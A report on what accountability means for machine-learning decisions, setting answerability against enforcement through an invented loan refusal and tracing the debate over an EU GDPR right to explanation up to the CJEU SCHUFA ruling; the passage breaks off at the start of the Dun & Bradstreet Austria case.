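# Accountability as Answerability in Machine Learning and the Right to Explanation: What the Framing Leaves Out

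## What accountability is, and which part of it is answerability

Accountability is a relation between someone who acts and someone who may call that actor to account, as a parliament does with a minister or a court with a public agency. The word comes from bookkeeping. Bovens recounts in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that in 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they owned, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. In modern politics, the authorities now have to account for themselves to the citizens instead.

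Banks, employers, hospitals and courts now use computer models to help them decide about people, so the same demand is made of machine learning. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) reports that most ethical guidelines on artificial intelligence mention accountability. People who ask for accountability are very often asking for an explanation. *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies* (Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2022) observes that AI ethics researchers commonly stress the duty to explain and often put it first. European data protection law contains a matching right to explanation. How much an explanation helps the person who receives it depends on what else accountability includes.

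### A refused loan

This report uses one invented case throughout. A woman applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank buys her score from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's debts and payments. A software vendor built the model that computes the score. The woman's debt ratio, the size of her debts relative to her income, is 20%, but the bureau has recorded it as 40%. This error makes her score too low, and the bank refuses her the loan because of the score. She would have received the loan if the bureau had recorded the correct figure.

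A machine learning model is a computer program whose rule nobody wrote by hand. Developers collect records of past cases (here, borrowers and whether they repaid) and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those records. The finished model takes in a new applicant's data and returns a score. People can understand how some models produce their scores. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) gives linear regression as the typical example, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Other models, which researchers call black boxes, combine their inputs in far too many steps for a person to follow. The developers know how they trained such a model and can inspect every number in it, but they still cannot state a rule that explains one applicant's low score.

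A post-hoc explanation gets around the difficulty by using a second method, separate from the model, to give a readable account of an output after the fact, such as which input affected it most or what change to the inputs would have changed it. The loan applicant might learn that her debt ratio counted most heavily against her. That would correctly describe how the model treated her data, but the 40% in the data would still be wrong.

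### The parts of the relation

Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, wrote about the institutions of the European Union, but AI researchers have since borrowed the analysis. Bovens complained that "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions, a word for anything people like about government, and proposed a narrow definition. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum may question the actor and then pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

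The actor can be a person or an organisation. So can the forum that receives the account, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament or an audit office. The forum need not have appointed the actor or given it its task, and courts usually have done neither. The obligation may be legal or informal, but the actor must feel obliged to come forward, and the account must go to a particular forum. Bovens therefore does not count transparency as accountability. An agency that publishes its files makes them available to possible forums, but perhaps none of them ever reads the files.

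Once the actor has given its account, the forum can question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Then it judges. Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of sanctions, because this possibility separates being held to account from a non-committal supply of information. Sanctions need only be possible, since the forum may approve of the account. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish anyone but are still good at securing redress. Consequences include fines, civil remedies and ruined reputations, as well as the forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failing and leave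 parliament to put pressure on the minister.

The loan case has three actors: the bank that refused the loan, the bureau that kept the false record and the vendor that built the model. The applicant is one possible forum, and a regulator or a court is another. Suppose the only duty in force is a duty to explain, and the bank complies scrupulously. It writes to the applicant that her score was too low and that a debt ratio of 40% was the main reason. There is now an actor, a forum, an obligation and an account of the conduct, but it is less clear whether there is also a justification. Porter and colleagues point out that explanation techniques can show which inputs weighed most in an output, but that the people who built or used the model have to give the reasons why it was right to rely on that output.

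She writes back that her ratio is 20%. If the duty to explain includes answering questions, the bank must reply, and it truthfully says that it took the figure from the bureau. She correctly concludes that the refusal rests on a mistake. In a sense she has passed judgement, but only privately. A pure duty to explain ends at this step. It does not require the bank to weigh her objection or anyone to decide who is right, and it leaves both the false entry and the refusal in place.

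Even when someone has a duty to answer, the answer can be inadequate. Loi and Spielkamp, who divide accountability into responsibility, answerability and liability to sanctions, describe a public official who uses software to rank job candidates. Asked for her reasons, she says honestly that she had little time and that the software looked like the fairest and most accurate method available. She does not know that it is unsuitable for this kind of post, because nobody trained her to use it properly. No reasonable person should find her answer satisfactory. Loi and Spielkamp add that if the public may question the official but not the company that developed the technology, answerability exists in form only. The bank's reply to the loan applicant has the same weakness. The bank can tell her that the figure came from the bureau, but unless the bureau also owes her an account, she can take her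 questions no further.

### Answerability and enforcement

In *¿Qué es la rendición de cuentas?* (2004), a reworked Spanish version of a 1999 English essay, the political scientist Andreas Schedler divides political accountability into answerability and enforcement. Answerability is officials' obligation to inform the public about their decisions and to justify them. Enforcement is the capacity to sanction officials who have violated their duties.

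Schedler's answerability involves much more than a letter of explanation. It covers questions about both facts and reasons, and it allows follow-up questions, since the first answer is often vague or unconvincing. Other writers define answerability more narrowly. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a book chapter from Cambridge University Press, uses the term only for the first step, in which the actor gives its reasons, and treats questions and judgement as a second step. The choice of definition matters little for the loan applicant, because both leave the consequences outside answerability.

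Schedler's most dramatic example of missing enforcement is Nigeria's Second Republic (1979–1983). A code of conduct required public officials to declare their assets regularly. A bureau was to check the declarations, and a special tribunal was to punish violations. The bureau never had the staff to investigate, and the tribunal never came into being because the legislature did not pass the necessary law. Bribery, extortion and embezzlement grew out of control, and Schedler counts the resulting disenchantment with democracy among the causes of the 1983 coup. Because the checking failed along with the punishment, the case cannot show what honest, well-checked declarations would have achieved on their own.

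In a second, clearer example, a policeman kills an unarmed prisoner in his custody and goes free. Schedler argues that even if a journalist publishes the story or a human rights ombudsman recommends an arrest, this does not satisfy the principle of accountability. Schedler uses the phrase "accountability light" for bodies, such as Mexico's human rights commissions, that can investigate serious abuses but issue only non-binding recommendations.

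One might expect Schedler to conclude, with Bovens, that there is no accountability without possible consequences. The essay takes a different turn. Information, justification and sanction make up the full, typical case, but an instance can lack one of them and still count, just as a birthday cake with a slice missing is still a birthday cake. Central bankers who accept the idea of accountability often equate it with explaining their decisions in public after they have made them in isolation. Truth commissions, in Chile after the dictatorship and in South Africa after apartheid, exposed crimes and typically had no harsher penalty at their disposal than the exposure. (Schedler is visibly uneasy about the commissions, given how grave the crimes were.)

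The definition alone will not settle the argument, because Schedler allows a duty to explain to be called "accountability" and Bovens does not. It seems more useful to ask what the part of accountability that answerability leaves out would have done for the person concerned. People who follow a central bank may get most of what they want from its reasons, because the reasons help them judge what it will do next. The loan applicant has also been given reasons, but she wanted a loan, or at least an accurate file.

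### The philosophers' three senses

Philosophers use the same vocabulary to ask a different question, namely what makes a person a fitting target of praise, blame and related responses, and they disagree about the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces an influential distinction between attributability and accountability to Gary Watson. An action is attributable to a person when it reveals something about what that person values. Holding the person accountable for it is a further step that involves making demands and responding adversely when the person fails to meet them.

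David Shoemaker argued for a threefold division, first in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) and then in a book, which Shoemaker (2018) summarises in *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins*. Each sense goes with its own family of emotions:

- Attributability concerns character. We admire or disdain people for what their conduct expresses about their deepest cares and commitments.
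- Answerability concerns judgement. It applies when we can sensibly ask someone why they did a thing instead of not doing it, and the fitting responses are regret or pride in oneself, disapproval or approval in others.
- Accountability concerns regard for other people. The typical responses are gratitude and anger, and the anger carries a demand that the offender acknowledge the slight.

*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith 2012) retells an example about a married couple from Shoemaker's article. Every year Martha hints at what she would like for her anniversary, but George brings her carnations, the flowers she likes least. Eventually she stops hinting. She is disappointed in him, and he is answerable for how little thought he gives the day, but she has no wish to punish him. In a second version, she discovers that he has been having affairs and attacks him with a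 golf club. Here she holds him accountable, in Shoemaker's sense, for flouting a basic demand of the relationship. Shoemaker's example of attributability alone is a divorced woman who cannot stop caring about her former husband, although she knows that he treated her horribly. Her attachment shows something about who she is, but Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify it, since it never rested on reasons.

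Smith accepts that Martha's reactions differ but denies that this shows two kinds of responsibility. Suppose that one year Martha loses patience over the carnations and tells George, with resentment, that she cannot stand them. She now seems to be holding him to account, though neither George nor his behaviour has changed. Smith holds that what varies is how serious the failing is and how the other person responds to it, and that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. This objection is stronger against versions of the theory in which the victim's reaction determines the kind of responsibility than against the later version, in which Shoemaker separates the three senses by the capacities each requires. Talbert (2018), in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, nevertheless doubts that those requirements are well enough motivated to keep the senses apart.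 Theorists still disagree about how many senses there are, and Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, lists theories that recognise three, two or one.

This report doesn't need to settle that dispute, but it must keep the two vocabularies separate. For Bovens, giving an account is part of accountability, so nobody can be accountable without being answerable. In Shoemaker's theory the two are independent, and many adults with mild intellectual disabilities are accountable without being answerable, because they can feel for others but have difficulty weighing reasons. Shoemaker is writing about the capacities of individual people, whereas Bovens is writing about an arrangement between parties, many of them organisations. In Bovens's sense, one can ask whether a bank owes a customer an account without first deciding whether a bank is capable of empathy. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability*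 (2010) also describes a looser usage, accountability as a virtue, in which calling an organisation accountable simply means praising it.

In this report, "accountability" follows Bovens's 2007 definition and means the whole relation, including possible consequences. "Answerability" means the part of that relation in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The actor is always a person or an organisation, never the model. Machines cannot explain anything, as Porter and colleagues remark, and "explainable" systems is shorthand for techniques that help people explain those systems. "Moral responsibility" refers to blame in the philosophers' sense.

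Answerability in the loan case would work as well as possible if the bank explained why it refused, the bureau explained how it came to record 40%, and the vendor explained how the model turns a debt ratio into a score. Each explanation would be accurate, clear and addressed to the applicant. What part of accountability might still be missing?

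## The research programme that treats accountability as giving explanations

People who build and study machine learning models often come to accountability when a model has affected someone, nobody can follow its workings, and the people who used it ought to say something about what happened. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) works out in detail what they should say. Finale Doshi-Velez is a computer scientist at Harvard, and Mason Kortz works at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic. Their paper, revised in 2019, grew out of more than a dozen meetings of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. The second version, from November 2017, has "accountability" in its title but does not define it. Readers have to infer the meaning from the paper's aims for explanations, which are to prevent errors, increase trust and settle disputes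 about whether a decision-maker used certain criteria properly.

### What an explanation should contain

In everyday speech any clarifying information can count as an explanation. An engineer can explain how a model works in general, as a cook explains how to bake a cake, without mentioning any particular decision. Doshi-Velez and Kortz's group wanted something narrower. For them an explanation is a description, in terms a human can understand, of how a decision-maker got from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. It should let an observer judge how far a given input influenced or settled the output, so it must answer at least one of these questions:

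- What were the main factors in the decision? Someone might want to confirm that a court considered a child's interests in a custody case, or that a prosecutor did not consider race.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? This helps when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses, like race in American college admissions.
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one? A bank may properly take income into account, but perhaps not to different degrees for similar applicants.

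In the loan case, the bank could answer all of these questions. The main factor was the applicant's recorded debt ratio of 40%. With a ratio of 20%, she would have received the loan. Her neighbour, who has the same salary and debts, received one because his file shows a ratio of 20%. Learning that 20% would have been enough helps her most, because it shows that the bureau's mistake made the difference.

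Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a tester can learn whether an input affected a decision without looking inside the model. The tester changes that input, runs the model again and sees whether the output changes. To learn whether gender affected a loan decision, for instance, the tester submits the same application twice, changing only the gender. The law does not require human decision-makers to describe the signals in their neurons, and the group see no reason to require the equivalent from a computer. Testing inputs this way also lets a company explain a decision without revealing how its model works. The group acknowledge that a small proportion of decisions might be too complex to explain.

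### When someone owes an explanation

Explanations take time and effort. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, which is why hospitals ask this of new doctors and not of experienced ones. The group therefore looked for the circumstances in which society thinks an explanation is worth its cost, and found three conditions:

- The decision affected someone other than the decision-maker. An investor who loses her own money owes nobody an explanation, but one who loses a client's money may well owe the client one.
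- It would be useful to know whether the decision was a mistake. In law, the use is normally to assign blame and compensate the injured person, though an explanation can also improve later decisions.
- There is some reason to suspect a mistake. The inputs may look wrong, as when a surgeon refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon. The outcome may make no sense, as when a driverless car veers off an empty road. Or the decision-maker may be in a position to benefit at other people's expense, as company directors sometimes are.

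The conditions come in degrees. Weaker evidence of a mistake is enough to demand an explanation if the injury is serious and someone could plainly put it right. If the evidence is strong, people may demand an explanation even for a fairly minor harm.

The need for prior suspicion could cause problems in lending. The loan applicant knows her debts are small, so the refusal surprises her and she has grounds to ask why. Someone with larger debts might find a refusal believable and never ask, even if the bureau had made the same kind of mistake in her file.

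American law broadly fits these conditions. A person who sues must generally show an injury that the defendant caused and a court could redress, and must produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the defendant has to answer. Beyond that, the group found much variety. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. Couples once had to give grounds for a divorce and no longer do. The group attributed some of this variety to historical accident.

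They concluded that AI systems should, for now, meet the standard the law already sets for humans. Companies could then not use a model to escape a duty they would otherwise have, and developers would not have to spend money on explanations that no law requires. The group admitted that there was little data on what explanations would cost, and expected to revisit the question.

Humans and machines meet the standard in different ways. People can usually give reasons afterwards, though the reasons are often inaccurate, and social pressure can affect them. A computer can reproduce its inputs and intermediate steps exactly, but only if its designers decided in advance to store them. The standard is also only as demanding as the law it copies. A bank that replaces its loan officers with a model must give customers the same explanation its loan officers had to give, which in some places may be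 very little.

### The alternatives to explanation

The paper treats explanation as one means of achieving accountability and compares it with two others. When the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard announced the paper, Doshi-Velez called explanation "one tool toward that end".

One is a theoretical guarantee, a proof that a system has a certain property. People trust encryption because of such proofs, without asking for an explanation. The group considers a proof the best tool where one is available, but most real problems are too untidy to formalise completely. The other is statistical evidence, which might show that an aircraft landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots, or that a lender approves more loans for men than for women in otherwise similar circumstances. Some kinds of discrimination only show up in such totals, but statistics cannot establish who was at fault in a particular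 decision.

On this account, explanation works best when the objectives are unclear and the inputs might be wrong. The loan case supports this. A proof that lower debts always raise the score would hold for the vendor's model but would not reveal that the 40% figure was false. A study might find that the bureau gets one record in a hundred wrong, but the applicant would still not know whether hers was one of them. If an explanation mentioned the 40%, she would see the error at once.

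### Accountability as answerability

Other authors do define accountability, several of them through answerability. In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi start from the relation Bovens described between an actor and a forum, and treat it as a relation of answerability that usually accompanies a delegation of power. The relation is possible only under three conditions. Each side must recognise the other's authority, since otherwise the actor reports only as a favour. The forum must be able to interrogate the actor. And the forum's scrutiny must limit what the actor can do with the delegated power.

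They then divide the relation into seven features, which they illustrate with a bank that relies on discriminatory data. Their illustration needs only small changes to fit the loan case:

| Feature | Question | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What for? | Lending to consumers |
| Range | About what? | The refusal and the score behind it |
| Agent | Who? | The bank |
| Forum | To whom? | The applicant |
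| Standard | According to what? | Decisions should rest on accurate records |
| Process | How? | She requests an explanation |
| Implications | What follows? | Possibly a revised decision |

The word "possibly" in the last row comes from Novelli and colleagues. A customer who requests an explanation may get a revision, but they do not say what would oblige the bank to grant one. The omission is deliberate, because they list enforcement separately among the goals that accountability can serve. The others are compliance (binding the actor to standards), report (recording and explaining its conduct) and oversight (gathering evidence and evaluating the conduct). Policy-makers can emphasise some of these goals and neglect others. In their view, a regime that lacks one of the goals is still an accountability regime, though a surrogate for the full kind. They think the emphasis should be on both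 report and enforcement once something has gone wrong.

So their "answerability" is considerably wider than the duty to explain and justify that the word refers to here. The same is true of the term in Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022). Their *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* surveys the many taxonomies of accountability and concludes that a sense of answerability appears to lie at the core of each. The definitions it quotes in support all mention consequences as well. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's includes punishment and rectification, Schedler's includes punishment for misconduct, and Reuben Binns's includes a possible sanction if the forum finds the justification inadequate. One could as easily conclude from these quotations that the common core is explanation backed by consequences, rather than explanation alone.

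Williams and colleagues would probably not object, since their main argument supports a similar conclusion. They put the terms used in AI policy in a sequence. Transparency makes information available, intelligibility makes it understandable, and explanation fits it to a particular audience. Reviewability lets outsiders look for what they need instead of accepting what the operator chooses to tell them. Accountability comes last, and the rest depend on it, because an organisation that faces no consequences for failing to explain itself has little reason to take the duty seriously. On this view, a duty to explain can do little to produce accountability unless some accountability already exists.

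### Accountability as checking what was promised

In *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) instead treat accountability as the ability to tell whether a system works as promised, which they consider necessary for deciding who deserves blame. In their view, what the system should promise, such as safety or fairness, is a moral decision for the public and its representatives, not technologists.

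This definition demotes explanation further. Kim and Doshi-Velez list five families of methods, and only some of them help anyone understand a model:

- Developers can publish their code, or describe their data and how they trained the model. A description may suggest where to look for a problem, but it cannot confirm that there is none.
- They can build a model simple enough for people to follow. In some fields, such as image recognition, simple models perform much worse.
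- Investigators can inspect the outputs of a finished model. Some popular methods highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, but researchers found that many of these produced similar pictures for a trained network and a random one. People had overlooked the problem partly because the pictures showed what they expected to see.
- Regulators or companies can measure performance before and after release. This catches small disparities that add up over many loans, but somebody has to choose in advance what to measure.
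- Designers can guarantee a property mathematically, for example that a higher income always raises a credit score. The guarantee may fail when its assumptions do.

Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, similarly treats accountability as mainly a way to verify compliance with standards people have already agreed on. Theories of accountability cannot determine what those standards should be. Lechterman also calls the lack of ways to appeal against algorithmic decisions a glaring injustice, so he evidently thinks people need more than verification.

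In the loan case, whether an inspector finds the failure depends on whose promise the inspector checks. The vendor promised that its model would give low scores to people with high debt ratios, and the model did so, so an inspector who checked only the model would find nothing wrong. The failure was in the record, and an inspector would find it only by checking what the bureau and the bank had promised to do.

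### The argument step by step

These authors differ in their definitions but share a line of thought about why explanation matters. None of them states it in quite this form, and its conclusion is stronger than anything Doshi-Velez and Kortz's group assert. Someone would have to believe that conclusion to treat a duty to explain as enough.

1. Decisions that rely on models sometimes wrong people, and a forum cannot hold anyone to account for a wrong that it cannot detect.
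2. The bare output of a model does not reveal whether a decision was wrong. The applicant's refusal would look the same if her debt ratio really were 40%.
3. An explanation identifies the factors behind the output, and an observer can compare them with the facts and with the standards for such decisions.
4. The people who use models can provide explanations like this in many cases, at a tolerable cost.
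5. Therefore a duty to explain makes many wrongs detectable.
6. Therefore a duty to explain secures accountability. *(This step needs a further premise about consequences.)*

The claims about feasibility and cost are disputable, but the reasoning is sound up to the conclusion that a duty to explain makes many wrongs detectable. Getting from detection to accountability requires a further premise, that somebody has both the power and the obligation to act when a wrong comes to light, and none of the earlier steps supports it.

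If accountability means only being able to check whether a system behaves as promised, an explanation that lets people check is enough to secure it. If accountability also includes consequences, as it does for Novelli and colleagues, explanation supplies only part of it. Adopting the narrower definition brings the applicant no closer to a loan, and Kim and Doshi-Velez themselves describe checking as necessary for blame, which does not make it sufficient.

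Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation &lt; Justification*, include the missing premise in their account of the forum. They argue that accountability requires justification and justification requires explanation, but that an institution must justify itself to someone with "meaningful powers of oversight and enforcement". The applicant has no such powers unless the law gives her some, though a regulator may use its own on her behalf.

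*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) sets out a definition of accountability that the political scientist Staffan Lindberg distilled from the social sciences, in which one party has the right to make another explain its decisions within some domain and to sanction it for failing to explain. Lindberg distinguishes this from a right to sanction the other party for what it did. Under this definition, a bank that promptly and truthfully explains why it refused an application has met its duty, and the applicant has no ground to penalise it, however bad the refusal was. A law could impose large fines for failing to explain and still leave the wrong decision in place.

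Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, also describes accountability as a relationship focused on answerability, in which organisations keep records so that a forum can assign praise, blame and consequences. His opening example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance software failed 37 seconds after launch in 1996. The rocket destroyed itself, causing direct losses of about $370 million. A board of inquiry traced the failure to a piece of code that served no purpose after liftoff, and to the people who had let it keep running without fully understanding the implications. Although the inquiry explained the failure very well, it did not lead to any individual or part of the development team being held directly responsible.

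Kroll does not regard this as necessarily a failure of accountability. The European Space Agency could blame the whole development organisation, and engineering practices changed significantly. I think the agency's position matters most here, because it could act on what it learned. Someone who has a refusal letter and a correct explanation of it is in a much weaker position.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and their colleagues nearly state the missing premise. Their second condition for owing an explanation is that people can act on it, and they write that without recourse for the harm, nothing justifies the cost of explaining. Their example is a gambler who wins at roulette. The casino cannot recover its money and would learn nothing useful from the gambler's strategy, so it has no reason to demand an explanation of the bet. Most of their examples come from American law, where a court that can order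 a remedy is usually already involved. The premise about consequences is therefore often true in a lawsuit, and an explanation may be exactly what the injured person lacks.

The remedy, though, comes from the court, and the group assume it without arguing for it. If the loan applicant had no way to correct her file or reopen the decision, their principle would not give her one. It would weaken her claim to an explanation, leaving her to argue that an explanation might help with her next application. They discuss a borrower who is refused for insufficient income because of a bookkeeping error, and remark that this person would probably expect to get the loan. The remark illustrates a technical requirement that an explanation should correctly predict what the model would do with a corrected input, which is a separate question from whether the lender must run the corrected application.

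### Revisions from 2025 and 2026

Some newer papers still centre on explanation or justification but add to it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a program that translates laws into a form a computer can check, then tests whether the explanation for a decision is legally admissible. The researchers keep the facts of a case fixed and change only the decision, to see whether the program detects that the explanation no longer supports it. They state that detection alone is insufficient for accountability, so the program also identifies the legal provision at issue, which would give an applicant something specific to cite in an appeal. But the program does not check whether the decision was correct, so an explanation that applies the right rule to a false debt ratio could pass.

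*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) goes back to definitions of accountability from health care and politics that include more than justification. In the health care definition, by Emanuel and Emanuel, one party justifies its actions and another party with an interest in them holds it responsible. A legitimate demand may require the actor to change what it is doing as well as justify it.

The largest revision comes from a management research paper, *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), which ties answerability to an identifiable authority, reasons that others can inspect, a forum entitled to demand an account, and effective intervention. The person who authorises a decision must have a real opportunity to alter, limit or refuse it. A signature is not enough, and extensive documentation can even hide who had the authority. The paper argues that answerability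 should be proportionate to a person's influence and control. It does not require executives to reconstruct every operation of a model, which it considers neither feasible nor necessarily informative. By this test, a bank employee with no power to reopen the applicant's case is the wrong person to answer her, even if the employee's letter is clear and honest.

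## The right to explanation in European data protection law

If the loan applicant lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her rights against organisations that use data about her, including the bank. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2016, and it has bound companies directly in every member state since May 2018. It mentions an explanation only once, in a non-binding passage, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether it contained a right to one. The EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that it does. National courts are still working out what the right entitles a refused applicant to, mostly in cases about credit scores.

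### The articles and the recital

In the GDPR, the "data subject" is the person the data are about, and the "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The bank and the credit bureau are both controllers. The vendor is not a controller if it only supplied the model and has no say over anyone's data.

Three provisions oblige a controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and the expected consequences for the person. The wording is the same each time, but the duty arises at different moments:

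| Provision | When the controller owes the information | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | When it collects data from the person | The bank, when she applies |
| Article 14(2)(g) | When it obtains data from somebody else | The bureau, which gets her debts from lenders |
| Article 15(1)(h) | When the person asks | Either of them, after the refusal |

Article 15 also entitles her to the data themselves, whether or not anyone has made an automated decision. She can ask the bureau what it has on file about her, and the 40% will be included.

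All three provisions refer to Article 22 for the meaning of "automated decision-making". Its first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

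The safeguards listed in Article 22 do not include an explanation. Recital 71 gives a longer list: specific information, human intervention, the chance to express a view, "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" and the chance to challenge the decision.

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law. Legislators use them to give their reasons for the law, as the EU treaties require. Courts consult recitals when an article is unclear, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held repeatedly that a recital has no binding force and cannot justify a departure from the articles. Otherwise legislators could use recitals to impose duties that they had failed to agree on as law.

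In 2014 the European Parliament voted for a draft of the General Data Protection Regulation in which an article gave people a right to a human assessment and to an explanation of the decision reached after it. During negotiations with the member states' governments, the explanation was moved from the article to a recital. The recital kept the phrase "after such assessment", although the human assessment it referred to had by then become "human intervention".

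### Three readings of "meaningful information"

Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the argument in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They predicted that the GDPR would in effect create a right to ask for an explanation of a decision an algorithm had made about you. They based this on the duty to give meaningful information about the logic involved. They reasoned that such information is meaningful only if a person can understand it, so the controller must at least be able to describe how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. For example, it should be possible to find out which inputs matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority. Goodman and Flaxman wrote mainly for machine learning researchers, and spent more time on what the right would require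 of them than on whether the text granted it.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, examined the text much more closely. The title of their 2017 article, which begins *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, states their conclusion about the GDPR. They pointed out that an explanation can be about a system in general (what data it uses, how it weighs them, what categories it sorts people into) or about one specific decision (why this woman got this score). Nobody can explain a specific decision until it exists. Their argument then ran as follows:

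1. Article 22 lists the safeguards that people must have, and an explanation is not among them. Recital 71 mentions one but does not bind, and the legislators had considered putting it in the article and had left it out.
2. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a controller obtains data, before it has decided anything. The "logic involved" can therefore only be the logic of the system in general.
3. People can use Article 15 after a decision, but its wording is identical, and the phrase "envisaged consequences" looks to the future. So it too covers only the system in general.

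Wachter and colleagues also drew on how courts had treated the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive that already gave people access to the "logic" of automated decisions. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled under the older law that the credit bureau SCHUFA could keep the weights in its scoring formula secret. They concluded that the GDPR contained only a right to be informed about the system, and only where no human took part in the decision. They considered this a defect and urged legislators to add a right to explanation.

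Later in 2017 Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the data subject, who is usually not an expert and wants it for some purpose. The GDPR gives her other rights, including the right to contest a decision, so the information must at least let her use them. On this view a right to explanation follows from Articles 13 to 15, whatever it is called, and the recital only supports that reading. Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between explaining the system and explaining a specific decision. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who fully understood the system and knew the inputs could work out why it produced a particular score.

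That last objection is right in principle but does not help a layperson much. An engineer could use a full description of a black-box model to reproduce the applicant's score, but the applicant still would not understand how it was reached. She needs someone to apply the general logic to her case.

The narrow reading would have served her reasonably well. The bureau would have told her that its model uses debt ratios and that a higher ratio lowers the score. She could then have asked for her data, seen the 40% and connected it to her score. The dispute matters much more to someone whose file is accurate and who cannot see why it led to a low score. This person would learn from general information that income, debts and payment history all count, which most borrowers could have guessed.

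### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

The CJEU first had to interpret Article 22 in a case about who owes the explanation, which involved the company SCHUFA (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). According to its own figures, SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly Germany's whole adult population. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a paper by the country's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, repeats these figures.

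A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what it had recorded and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. In October 2018 OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

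In *Case C‑634/21*, decided on 7 December 2023, the CJEU considered the three conditions of Article 22(1). First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but the court thought it broad enough to cover calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring did. Third, it must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score is insufficient. The CJEU therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit.

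The judges also worried that customers could be left without an explanation if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bureau could then decline to explain the score because it had made no decision. The bank might owe an explanation, but it could not give one because banks generally do not know how the bureau calculated the score.

The loan applicant was in this position when the bank told her that the 40% came from the bureau and she had nobody else to question. After the SCHUFA ruling, she can demand an explanation from the bureau if the bank relied heavily on its score. The vendor still does not have to explain anything to her, but the bureau is responsible for explaining its scores even when it produces them with somebody else's model.

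The ruling's second consequence was potentially more serious for SCHUFA. The CJEU reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects. Scoring that determines credit decisions is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covers it. Germany had a statute on scoring, but the Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it was sufficient, since it regulated how companies use scores and not how bureaus produce them. The CJEU left them to examine this, but required any national law authorising such scores to give people at least the chance to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the result.

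The CJEU's ruling depends largely on the finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score is too low. The court did not specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score or who has to prove that reliance. The question of proof turned out to be important because rejected customers cannot see how the bank made its decision.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

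The case that established the right to an explanation arose when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract for 10 euros a month with a woman known as CK. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (then called Bisnode) had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

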